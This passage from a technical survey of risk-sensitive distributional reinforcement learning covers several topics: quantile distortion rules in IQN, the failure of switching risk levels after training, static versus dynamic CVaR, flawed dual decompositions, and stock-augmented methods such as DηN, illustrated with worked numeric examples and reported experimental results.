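The distribution alone does not produce these gains. With the weight on the tail control set to zero, the science-trained model scored 36.44%, below PPO. It scored 36.97% at half the chosen weight and 37.41% at twice the chosen weight, so only one of the four settings, the chosen weight, gave a clear advantage. Most of the drop at half weight comes from two short exams of 30 and 40 questions.

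A successor, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), replaces quantiles with a *flow*, a learned rule that moves random numbers step by step until they are distributed like the return. DFPO scored 40.25% after science training, again against 37.34% for PPO. In a test that added its parts one at a time, the distributional loss alone gave 36.63%, the flow raised this to 38.32%, and constraints on the tails and on the flow's paths accounted for most of the remaining gain. In long dialogue training, PPO fell to 61.55% while DFPO stayed at 87.31%, about a point above the untrained model. DFPO therefore seems most useful as protection against bad rewards.

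DisPPO (Zhou et al., 2026) also learns the full return distribution by quantile regression. *Start Classifying* cites it as the distributional alternative to its own approach but does not include it in its main comparisons. DVPO and DFPO have no HL-Gauss critic among their main baselines. Distributional critics and HL-Gauss critics have each beaten PPO with squared error, but they have not yet been compared with each other on the same task.

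### A comparison that would separate the two views

A fair test would compare three critics with the same network, bins, optimiser and cross-entropy loss, changing only the target. The first would use a bell curve centred on the mean target, as HL-Gauss does. The second would shift every atom of the next state's distribution, as C51 does, and put a bell curve of the same width around each. The third would use a single bell curve with the same mean and variance as the second critic's target, but not its shape.

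If all three scored alike, the loss and a little smoothing would be enough. If the second and third both beat the first, the benefit would come from varying the amount of smoothing with the uncertainty of the return. The detailed shape of the distribution would matter only if the second beat both of the others.

The tasks would need returns with many possible values, and the experiments would need enough repeated runs to detect differences of a few per cent. Language models would need graded rewards, such as partial credit for each part of a long task, rather than problems marked simply right or wrong. To test the claim about noise, researchers could add an HL-Gauss critic to DVPO's experiments and give it the same mislabelled answers.

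## Setting an agent's attitude to risk from one learned distribution

IQN normally acts on the average of quantiles at levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1. When Dabney and colleagues introduced it in 2018, they pointed out that drawing mostly low levels would make the agent cautious and drawing mostly high ones would make it bold. In the earlier example, action A always returns 5, while action B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 otherwise. If the agent draws levels only from 0 to 0.2, half of its draws for B give −30 and the other half give 10. B's average is then −10, which is its CVaR at 0.2, so the agent chooses A. It seemed that a designer could choose an agent's attitude to risk after the agent had learned a single distribution.

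### Bending outcomes or bending probabilities

In expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, the agent passes each return through a utility function U and maximises the average, E[U(Z)]. If U flattens out as returns grow, a loss matters more than an equal gain, and the agent is risk-averse. Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion works this way. In the economist Menahem Yaari's *dual theory* of 1987, the agent averages the returns themselves but adjusts their probabilities, giving bad or good outcomes extra weight.

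Expected utility theory and Yaari's dual theory differ in one axiom. Expected utility assumes *independence*: an agent that prefers A to B must still prefer A when an unrelated event might override both. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent receives the return from its action or loses 100, and neither action can return less than −100. An expected-utility agent can ignore the flip because it affects both actions equally. But for an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes is now −100 under either action, so it is indifferent between them. People regularly violate independence too. Yaari replaced it with an axiom about averaging the returns of two gambles quantile by quantile.

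The two approaches can lead to different choices, although Dabney and colleagues call them fundamentally equivalent. Suppose the designer divides every payoff by 100, so that A pays 0.05 and B pays 0.1 or −0.3. Each action's CVaR is also divided by 100, so the agent still prefers A. Under the exponential criterion with θ = 0.05, the agent preferred A at the original scale, but B's value is now almost 0.06, so the agent switches to B. With a distortion, the designer can rescale the rewards without changing the agent's attitude to risk.

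### Four ways to reweight quantiles

For each action, IQN's risk-adjusted score is

Q_β(s, a) = the average of F⁻¹(β(τ)) over τ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

where F⁻¹ is the learned quantile function for that state and action, and β converts each draw into the level that the agent looks up. Dabney and colleagues considered four families of β. In the table, Φ is the cumulative probability function of the standard normal distribution and η sets the strength of the distortion. The fourth column gives the probability that the agent in effect assigns to B's loss, which is really 0.1. A always scores 5.

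| Rule | β(τ) | η | Weight on B's loss | B's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | τ | – | 0.10 | 6 | B |
| CVaR | ητ | 0.2 | 0.50 | −10 | A |
| Wang, cautious | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | −0.75 | 0.30 | −1.9 | A |
| Wang, bold | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | 1.5 | 0.003 | 9.9 | B |
| Power, cautious | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1 + \|η\|)) | −2 | 0.27 | −0.8 | A |
| Power, bold | τ^(1/(1 + η)) | 2 | 0.001 | 10.0 | B |
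| Prospect theory | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | 0.71 | 0.05 | 8.2 | B |

CVaR ignores every quantile above its cut-off, while Wang's rule gives every quantile some weight. The power rule is easy to interpret when η is a whole number. For example, with η = −2, B's score is the expected worst result of three independent tries, and with η = 2 it is the expected best of three.

The last rule comes from prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, and the value 0.71 was fitted to their choices. IQN's version has the opposite effect. It turns a draw of 0.05 into a level of about 0.11, so the agent looks up extreme returns less often, and B's rare loss counts for about half of its true probability. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula in a later agent, *DSAC*, but to the cumulative probabilities instead of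 the sampled levels. This raises the weight on B's loss to 0.17 and lowers B's score to 3.4, so the agent would choose A. Wang's rule also changes direction between the two papers, because a positive η makes IQN bold and DSAC cautious. Copying a setting from one to the other could therefore reverse the agent's attitude to risk.

### Cautious and bold agents on six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues tested several of these rules on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders, and compared the agents by their ordinary average scores. Two cautious rules clearly beat the neutral agent in Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of them, CVaR at 0.1, scored somewhat lower than neutral in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The prospect-theory rule made almost no difference. The bold version of Wang's rule did significantly worse than neutral in three games and no better in the others,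 although the researchers had expected a bold agent to explore more.

They could not say why caution helped, but one of their suggestions was that a cautious agent tries to stay alive longer, which in many games also brings more points. An agent that already maximised its average score could not have gained from caution. The gains must therefore come from imperfect learning, or from the difference between the game's score and the discounted, clipped rewards used in training. The comparison used only average scores, so it did not test whether the cautious agents had fewer very bad games.

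The experiment also did not test changing the agent's attitude to risk after training. The agent used the risk-adjusted score both to choose its actions and to pick the next action for its training targets, so each attitude needed its own training run.

### Why a switch after training misleads

Designers have used learned distributions to control risk in three ways. They can train a risk-neutral agent and change the quantiles only when it acts, train an agent at one fixed risk level, or give the agent its risk level as an input and train it on many levels. Only the first approach changes the agent's attitude to risk without any training for it, which the 2018 idea seemed to make possible.

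However, a return distribution describes what happens under a particular policy. Suppose an agent can stop for a sure 4 or continue, without penalty, to the choice between A and B. A risk-neutral agent would continue and take B, so it learns B's distribution as the return from continuing. If the designer then switches it to CVaR at 0.2, continuing scores −10 and the agent stops. It misses the sure 5 it would have received by continuing and choosing A, because its estimate for continuing is still based on choosing B. Training with cautious choices in the targets corrects this, because the agent then learns that continuing leads to a sure 5.

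Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The guard lowers the mean return by 6.4 points, which is less than the extra steps on the long route do, so the short route has the higher mean return, but the long route has the higher CVaR at 0.05.

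| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, neutral | 3 | −73 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and when acting | −32 | −32 |
| Standard policy-gradient method for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

An agent that never reaches the target and never meets the guard gets exactly −32. The agent that switched to CVaR after training behaved erratically. It had the same mean return as an agent that never arrives, but some of its returns were below −32, which is possible only if it incurred the guard's penalty. Training with CVaR eliminated these penalties and made the agent's predictions match its policy, but the agent learned to stay away from the target altogether instead of taking the long route.

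Greenberg and colleagues call the cause "blindness to success". They traced it in detail in the policy-gradient method, which improves the policy directly and here learns only from the worst 5% of episodes. Early in training, about 10% of episodes reached the target by the long route, and this share later rose to as much as 50%. The method never learned from these episodes because none was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten rounds of training, nearly all the worst episodes had the same return of −32, so the method had no differences to learn from. The researchers argue that a CVaR-trained QR-DQN has a similar problem because it also chooses actions by their lowest returns.

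Their own method, CeSoR, starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst. Meanwhile, it generates more episodes with difficult conditions, such as a guard who is present more often. The agent can then learn that the long route works well even in bad conditions. CeSoR's mean return was only one point lower than that of the risk-neutral QR-DQN. However, the method requires control over the training environment, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere.

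### Training at one fixed level

Too much caution can also prevent an agent from learning to be safe. Ma and colleagues trained DSAC, a soft actor-critic agent with a quantile critic, on two navigation tasks. In the easier task, a point moves towards a goal past a danger zone, where it risks a penalty of 10 at each step. In the harder task, a four-legged robot must also learn to walk, and the penalty is 200. The table gives averages over five training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

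| Trained to maximise | Point: mean | Point: CVaR at 0.1 | Robot: mean | Robot: CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang, cautious | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |

On the easier task, training for CVaR at 0.1 gave the best CVaR at 0.1 and barely lowered the mean. On the harder task it gave by far the worst CVaR at 0.1, because the agent gave too little weight to high returns to learn how to finish the course. Wang's rule keeps some weight on good outcomes, and the agent trained with it did best on both measures. A designer who wants a high CVaR may therefore do better to train with a milder rule.

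Another solution is to stay cautious about known risks while being optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, did this with a categorical agent trained for CVaR at 0.25. If F(x) is the learned probability of a return of x or less and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, they replaced F(x) with

max(0, F(x) − c/√n)

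for every x below the highest possible return. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. With c = 1, after 100 tries of action B the shift is 0.1, which removes the loss of 30 entirely, so even a cautious agent will try B again. After 10,000 tries the shift is only 0.01, and B's CVaR at 0.2 is −8, close to its true value of −10.

In simulations of machine maintenance, HIV treatment and diabetes treatment, this agent learned cautious policies faster than agents that explored at random, and had fewer dangerous episodes while learning. For three simulated diabetes patients, the share of episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar was 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7%, compared with 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% under random exploration.

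Much less has been proved about such agents than about risk-neutral ones. Keramati and colleagues proved that their optimistic updates converge for a fixed policy, but they knew of no such proof for an agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest CVaR. They also note that the best policy for the CVaR of a whole episode can depend on the rewards collected so far, which an agent that sees only the current state cannot take into account.

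### One policy for many levels

An agent that receives its risk level as an input can learn a different behaviour for each level. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a navigation agent this way, drawing risk levels at random during training. At a level of 0.2, for example, the critic predicts the returns of an agent that will keep acting at 0.2, so its predictions match the policy. The designer can change the level after training. The agent was safer and performed better than both distributional and non-distributional alternatives.

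However, the agent has to learn many policies instead of one, which takes more experience. It also learns only about the kinds of risk measure it sees in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the approach to language models, describes a 2024 extension by Yoo and colleagues in which a second network proposes more varied risk measures.

### Choosing the level automatically

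With all of these methods, someone still has to choose the level. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed level suits every situation. They worked out the values for a small grid world in which a light south wind could turn the agent towards lava, then changed the wind and tried CVaR levels in steps of 0.1. The best level was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind.

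This is weak evidence, because they tested each level on only 100 episodes. In the east wind, the failure rate ranged from 34% at the best level to 49% at the worst. If all ten levels were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap about that large. The gaps in the other winds were also no larger than chance would explain.

Their experiments with simulated robots, in which friction and body mass varied by up to 20% between episodes, support the argument better. Among agents with fixed CVaR levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the most cautious one did best with a four-legged robot and worst with a one-legged hopping robot.

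Their method, ARA, makes the agent more cautious in unfamiliar states. It compares two networks: one has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error u is small in states like those that the agent has often visited and larger in new ones. After dividing u by its running average, ARA sets the CVaR level to

α = e^(−u)

An error of 0 makes the agent risk-neutral, an average error gives a level of 0.37, and an error three times the average gives 0.05. The agent uses this level both during and after training.

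With the four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than the neutral agent's and every fixed-level agent's. With the hopping robot, it roughly matched the best fixed-level agent. On a two-legged walker crossing difficult ground, ARA fell about a quarter as often as the neutral agent and a seventh as often as the fixed-level agents, although two of the fixed-level agents earned higher returns. On an easier walking task, ARA earned more than an agent with a fixed level of 0.25 but less than the neutral agent. Like the fixed-level agents, ARA was sometimes too cautious to explore.

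ARA uses epistemic uncertainty to set the weight it gives to aleatoric risk. This makes sense if an unfamiliar state is likely to be dangerous and the critic predicts some bad outcomes there. A lower α will not help against a danger missing from the learned distribution.

### Adding caution at deployment

A recent experiment shows that changing an agent's attitude to risk after training can go badly wrong. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained IQN as a risk-neutral agent to steer a simulated boat past obstacles and through whirlpools it could not observe. They then changed its rule for choosing actions without retraining it, and also tested their own agent, PAIQN. The table gives the percentage of successful trips on the hardest setting, over 150 layouts.

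| Rule at deployment | IQN | PAIQN |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.25 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 43.3 | 82.7 |
| CVaR at 0.75 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
| Mean | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| CVaR, level set by distance to obstacles | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| CVaR, level set by spread of the worst returns | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| Worst case over similar weightings | – | 86.7 |

IQN failed more often when it was meant to be more cautious. Even on the easiest setting, its success rate fell from 92.7% to 30.7% at a level of 0.25. In most of these failures, the boat hit something or left the permitted area. Only 1.3% of the trips ran out of time, so slowness explains few of the failures. Changing the level during the trip according to how close the obstacles were gave almost the same results as using the mean.

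PAIQN is designed to prevent this by varying the agent's preferences during training. The agent weights the quantiles randomly at each decision, and does so again when choosing the next action in its targets. The randomness fades, and by the 500,000th step only about 1% of the weight is random. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agent therefore approaches the usual risk-neutral values, apart from a small error from using a limited number of quantiles. But as a result, its final predictions assume an almost neutral policy, which may be why it still fails at a CVaR level of 0.25.

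At deployment, PAIQN scores each action by the worst average that it can get by slightly changing the weights on K = 64 quantiles:

score = the minimum of Σ wₖzₖ, subject to Σ wₖ log(Kwₖ) ≤ ρ

Here zₖ is the k-th quantile, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. With ρ = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the mean. The boat used ρ = 0.005, which lowers an action's score by roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of its return. For action B, this raises the weight on the loss from 0.10 to about 0.13 and lowers the score from 6 to about 4.7. CVaR at 0.2 raises that weight to 0.50, so PAIQN's rule is much less cautious.

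Most of PAIQN's gain came from its training. On the hardest setting it succeeded on 82.7% of trips even when it acted on the mean, 9.4 percentage points more than IQN. The cautious rule added another 4 points, or six more successful trips out of 150. In a second simulation, of a drone flying indoors, PAIQN reached its goal in 84.3% of flights, compared with 70.2% for IQN at its best fixed level. The drone used ρ = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and PAIQN did equally well when it acted on the mean. It crashed slightly more often than IQN, in 7.0% of flights compared with 6.2%. The researchers have not yet tested PAIQN on real vehicles.

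A designer may also learn about a particular danger only after training, such as a new area that a robot must avoid. The spread of returns is little help here, because the old rewards did not include that danger. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *TRAM*, start with several neutral policies trained for different goals and leave them unchanged. At each step, their method scores the actions under every policy j by

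Qⱼ(s, a) − c × riskⱼ

and takes the action with the highest score. Qⱼ is the value of the action for the new task if policy j acts afterwards, riskⱼ measures, for example, how much time that policy spends in the forbidden area, and c sets the strength of the caution. The method does not use a return distribution at all, but it faces the same difficulty as a switch after training. Each score assumes that one policy will stay in control, while the agent may change policies at the next step, so the estimated risk can differ from the real one.

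TRAM still reduced risk in simulation. With a robot arm, failures fell from 85% to 26%, and in a navigation task the agent entered the forbidden area in 20.9% of episodes, down from 50.2%. In a separate test with new goals, Chehade and colleagues compared TRAM with an agent they trained for about 40 minutes on the new task, with a limit on how often it could enter the area. That agent reached its goal in 99.7% of episodes but entered the area in 24%, well above its limit of 10%. At its most cautious setting, TRAM entered the area in 8.6% of episodes but reached the goal in only 10%.

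## Why choosing the safest-looking action at each step fails, and the repair

An agent whose training targets use cautious choices learns to predict its own cautious behaviour, but that behaviour may not be the best available. Such agents usually follow the per-step CVaR rule, one of the options that came with IQN. In each state, they take the action whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. That distribution covers only future rewards, but the designer usually cares about the total for the whole episode, and the reward already collected can change which action is best.

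### Static and dynamic risk

*Static risk* applies a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. The static CVaR at 0.5 is the mean return of the worst half of episodes. *Dynamic risk* applies the measure again at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows:

D(s, a) = CVaR[R + γ D(S′, A′)]

This is Bellman's equation with CVaR in place of the average. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes a trade-off between dynamic risk measures, which have Bellman equations and are *time-consistent*, and static ones, which are often easier to interpret. Time-consistency means that a plan that is best at the start still looks best halfway through. Under dynamic risk, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and repeated updates find its value. Under static risk, the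 best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Dynamic risk values are hard to relate to anything a designer wants. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that dynamic risk compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. If ten coin flips each pay 0 or 1, the total averages 5. The static CVaR at 0.5 is the average of the worst half of totals, about 3.8. The dynamic CVaR is 0, because the recursion counts only the worst half of each flip, which is 0.

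Lim and Malik noted in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that dynamic risk can also be too optimistic. Suppose a coin flip leads to either a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's CVaR at 0.5 is also 5, so the dynamic CVaR of the combined bet is 5. But the worst half of all outcomes includes every 0, and its mean is only 3.75.

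### A coin, then a choice

The per-step rule goes wrong in this small game. A coin flip first pays the agent 0 or 5. The agent then chooses between a certain 3 and an even chance of 0 or 8. Rewards are undiscounted, and the designer wants the highest static CVaR at level 0.5.

| Policy | Totals | Mean | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 3 | 3 or 8, equally likely | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
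| Always gamble | 0, 5, 8 or 13, equally likely | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gamble only after the 5 | 3 half the time, otherwise 5 or 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble only after the 0 | 0 a quarter of the time, otherwise 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

At the second step, the gamble's CVaR is 0, so an agent that follows the per-step rule always takes the 3 and scores 3. Showing it the coin would not help, because the rule counts only future rewards. The best policy scores 4 by gambling after a 0 and taking the 3 after a 5. An agent that cannot see or remember the coin cannot score more than 3, even by choosing at random.

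A cautious agent needs to know what it has already collected, because that affects whether it should gamble. In this game, it should gamble when it is behind. After a 0, taking the 3 gives a total of 3, which belongs to the worst half anyway, and the gamble raises the average there from 3 to 4. After a 5, taking the 3 secures a total of 8, while gambling might leave only 5. In other games the pattern reverses, and Lim and Malik describe an agent that can take more risk once it has collected plenty of reward.

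The game also illustrates time-inconsistency. Suppose an agent makes the best plan at the start and then sees the coin land on 0. If it now recalculates the CVaR of its remaining reward at level 0.5, it will abandon the plan and take the 3.

### A rule that optimises neither kind of risk

In the coin game the per-step rule at least finds the best dynamic policy, but it does not always do so in other tasks. Lim and Malik proved this with two small tasks, which I give here with convenient numbers and a CVaR level of 0.5.

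In the first task, one action pays a sure 0.1. The other leads with equal probability to a state that pays 1 or to a state that pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip. The coin-flip state has a dynamic value of 0, so the second action does too, and the best dynamic policy takes the 0.1. But an agent that follows the per-step rule has learned the second action's whole return distribution, which is 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.75. The second action's CVaR under that distribution is 0.5, so the agent chooses it over the sure 0.1.

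In the second task, the agent receives 1 and stops with probability 0.5. Otherwise it receives nothing and chooses between a sure 0.1 and a coin flip for 0 or 1. The flip has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the 0.1. The static CVaR of its total is then 0.1, whereas flipping would have made it 0.5. The rule fails to find the best policy here even though that policy needs no memory, since the task has only one decision.

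Under this hybrid rule, the agent passes whole return distributions back from later states to earlier ones, as static risk requires, but chooses each later action as if the episode had started in that state.

### Tracking the risk level does not work

In the coin game, the best agent acts on the mean (a CVaR level of 1) after a 0 and on the worst case (a level of 0) after a 5, so its level in effect changes from the initial 0.5. This suggests including the current risk level in the agent's state. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid, and for some years this approach looked like the practical way to optimise static CVaR.

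The method rests on a second way of writing CVaR. Imagine an opponent who can make bad outcomes more likely, but cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α. The CVaR at α is the lowest mean that the opponent can achieve. If the next state is s with probability p(s), and the opponent changes that probability to w(s), then

CVaR at α = the minimum over w of Σ w(s) × (CVaR at level αw(s)/p(s) of the return from s)

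This formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used it to search for the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level. Many later methods, including a distributional one, built on theirs.

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that this search can fail however fine the grid. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal chances, and α is 0.5. The second state gives a return of 10. In the first, the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Static CVaR is 0 if the agent takes the certain return and −14 if it gambles, so the best achievable value is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

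The value of 4 comes from letting the agent choose its actions after the opponent has reweighted the outcomes. If the opponent puts all the weight on the first state, the risk level there becomes 1, and the agent switches to the gamble and collects a mean of 40. The opponent does better by putting only 0.6 of the weight there. At the resulting risk level, both actions are worth 0, and the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real agent has to commit to a policy before the outcomes are reweighted, so no policy achieves this score.

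Hau and colleagues found a worse problem with entropic value at risk, a measure related to Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion: the published decomposition gave wrong answers even for a fixed policy. They corrected it for that case, but it still fails when used to search for the best policy. A decomposition does work for plain value at risk, which is a single quantile, because its formula takes a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level, not a minimum, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

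Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, worked out when the reported score is right. The opponent's worst reweighting of whole episodes implies a risk level at each step. The score is exact if the policy, given those levels, would take the actions it actually took. Otherwise the score is too high, and a designer who relies on it may think a policy safer than it is.

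They also showed that a better algorithm would not make a single policy optimal for all risk levels. In their example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each takes a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level would have to act the same way in all three cases.

### The repair: a threshold and a stock

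Methods that track past reward do not have this problem. Their basis is another formula for CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR at α = the maximum over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)] }

Here b is a threshold, and max(b − Z, 0) is the *shortfall*, the amount by which the return Z falls below b. The best b is the quantile at level α. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott used this formula to split the problem into two steps. The first finds the policy with the smallest mean shortfall for each b, and the second picks the best b.

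The first part is an ordinary average, so Bellman's method applies, provided that the agent knows how far it is from the threshold. Bäuerle and Ott therefore added a running record to the state, now often called the *stock*. It starts at c = −b, and after each reward R it becomes

c′ = (c + R) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the units of the current step. If the agent is 3 short and γ is 0.9, it needs a reward of 3.33 one step later to make up the difference.

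In the coin game, the stock after the coin is −b or 5 − b. With b = 8, a coin of 0 leaves the agent 8 short. Taking the 3 would leave it 5 short, while gambling leaves it 8 short half the time, an average of 4, so it gambles. A coin of 5 leaves it 3 short. Taking the 3 removes the shortfall completely, while gambling leaves an average of 1.5, so it takes the 3. The expected shortfall is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and the score is 8 − 2 × 2 = 4. Other thresholds do worse:

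| Threshold b | After a 0 | After a 5 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take the 3 | Either | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Take the 3 | Either | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Gamble | Take the 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | Gamble | Take the 3 | 4 | 2 |

Lim and Malik describe a procedure that finds the best policy for the current b, sets b to the α-quantile of that policy's returns, and repeats. This procedure can stop at a suboptimal policy. Starting from b = 3 in the coin game, the agent takes the 3 after a 0, the 0.5-quantile of its return is 3 again, and the procedure stops at a score of 3. Searching the whole range of thresholds avoids this problem.

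### One distribution for every threshold

A learner that includes the stock in its state has far more states to visit. Lim and Malik worried that it might have to repeat the same experience many times with different thresholds, so they tried a simpler repair. Their agent keeps one return distribution per state and action, as QR-DQN does, and uses the threshold only to choose actions.

The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that action's return distribution. After each reward it updates the threshold, then takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. It uses the same rule to choose the next action in its training targets. This can solve the coin game because the agent makes no choices after the last action, so that action's return doesn't depend on the threshold. In a longer game, the same action could lead to different returns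 depending on the agent's later choices, which depend on the threshold, and one distribution can't describe them all.

The theory covers only a special case. If there is a single best policy for static CVaR and it depends only on the current state, an agent with that policy's return distributions will follow it. Under a further condition, the new update leaves those distributions unchanged. Lim and Malik did not establish whether learning converges to them.

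The per-step rule still did worse in their experiments. In one task, the agent makes three decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For the last decision alone, the steadier reward has the higher CVaR at any level below about 0.8. Over all three decisions, luck partly averages out, so the steadier reward has the higher CVaR only below about 0.63. Between those levels, the per-step rule is too cautious. The repaired agent had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

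The repaired agent also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019, with the largest gains at low CVaR levels. On the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps at a CVaR level of 0.25, the per-step rule gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than risk-neutral training. The repaired agent's CVaR was better overall. The Atari test covered only one game with three random seeds, but it measured risk, which the original IQN tests on Asterix did not.

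*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) agreed about the problem but objected that the new update had no convergence proof, handled only CVaR, and took its threshold from a learned distribution that may be wrong. The paper's own algorithm, TQL, has a convergence proof, covers other risk measures and did better in the paper's tests. The objection about the threshold seems to me the most serious in practice, because a poor early policy produces a poor threshold, and the coin game shows how an agent can then get stuck.

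### Which goals a stock makes possible

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) took the full approach in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, using a separate return distribution for every combination of state, stock and action. They asked which goals an agent can reach by repeatedly improving one decision at a time, if it scores each action by the distribution of its stock plus its future return.

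The first requirement is *indifference to mixtures*. If one plan is at least as good as another in every state that might come next, it must also be at least as good before the agent knows which state will come. CVaR violates this requirement in the coin game. After a 0, the CVaR of the total at level 0.5 is 3 for taking the 3 and 0 for gambling, and the two best plans are the same after a 5. But before the coin lands, the plan that gambles after a 0 has the higher CVaR, 4 compared with 3. Expected shortfall meets the requirement because it is an average.

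The second requirement is that discounting two returns equally must not reverse their ranking. For tasks that may go on forever, the proofs also assume that a small change in the distribution can change the score only slightly. To see why, suppose an agent only wants to maximize its chance of a positive return, and can either collect 1 now or wait. Waiting one step doesn't lower that chance, since the discounted reward will still be positive. The same is true at every step, so an agent that looks one step ahead may wait forever and collect nothing.

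Most of the useful goals are averages of some function f of the final total x, where x is the starting stock plus the return:

| Goal | f(x) | Tasks covered by the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | x | Limited length, or endless with a discount |
| Return closest to a target, on average | −\|x\| | Limited length, or endless with a discount |
| Highest CVaR, once b is chosen | min(x, 0) | Limited length, or endless with a discount |
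| Best chance of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Limited length |
| Smallest squared distance from a target | −x² | Limited length |
| Best chance of beating a target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | Limited length, no discount |

Earlier work had shown that, without a stock, only the mean and exponential utilities can be optimized in undiscounted tasks of limited length. This is why Howard and Matheson's 1972 criterion, an exponential utility, worked without any record of past reward.

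For CVaR the designer still has to choose b. Ávila Pires and colleagues try a grid of values. If the grid points are ε apart and the policy is within ε of the best expected shortfall, the final CVaR is within 4ε of the best possible. The designer must guess how wide the grid should be.

### DηN and the Pong test

To try this with a neural network, the same researchers built DηN (pronounced "din"), which is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. It chooses the action with the highest average of f, both when it plays and when it computes its training targets. The designer can change its task without retraining it by changing the starting stock.

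One test used a small grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a riskier exit worth 3. The riskier exit was next to cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent headed for the safe exit at low CVaR levels and more often for the risky one as the level rose. Godbout and Durand had shown that no single policy based on risk levels can always do this. A policy based on stock can in principle, because each risk level gets its own starting stock.

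The agent sometimes collected nothing, which is wrong at any risk level. Small errors in the learned distributions could make every action appear to have no shortfall, and the agent then moved at random. Meanwhile its stock, divided by γ at every step, grew more negative until no reward could make up the difference.

The Pong test examined the agent's control over its score rather than its caution. Using f(x) = −|x|, the agent aimed to finish with a requested score, so it sometimes had to let its opponent win points. The table gives averages over 12 training runs, with later points discounted.

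| Requested score | Score obtained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Each agent came close to every request except the one for 4, probably because its training data contained too few games with such high scores. The researchers also had to shorten the episodes to 25 seconds. With a discount of 0.997 per step and 15 steps per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32, and later points hardly affect the goal.

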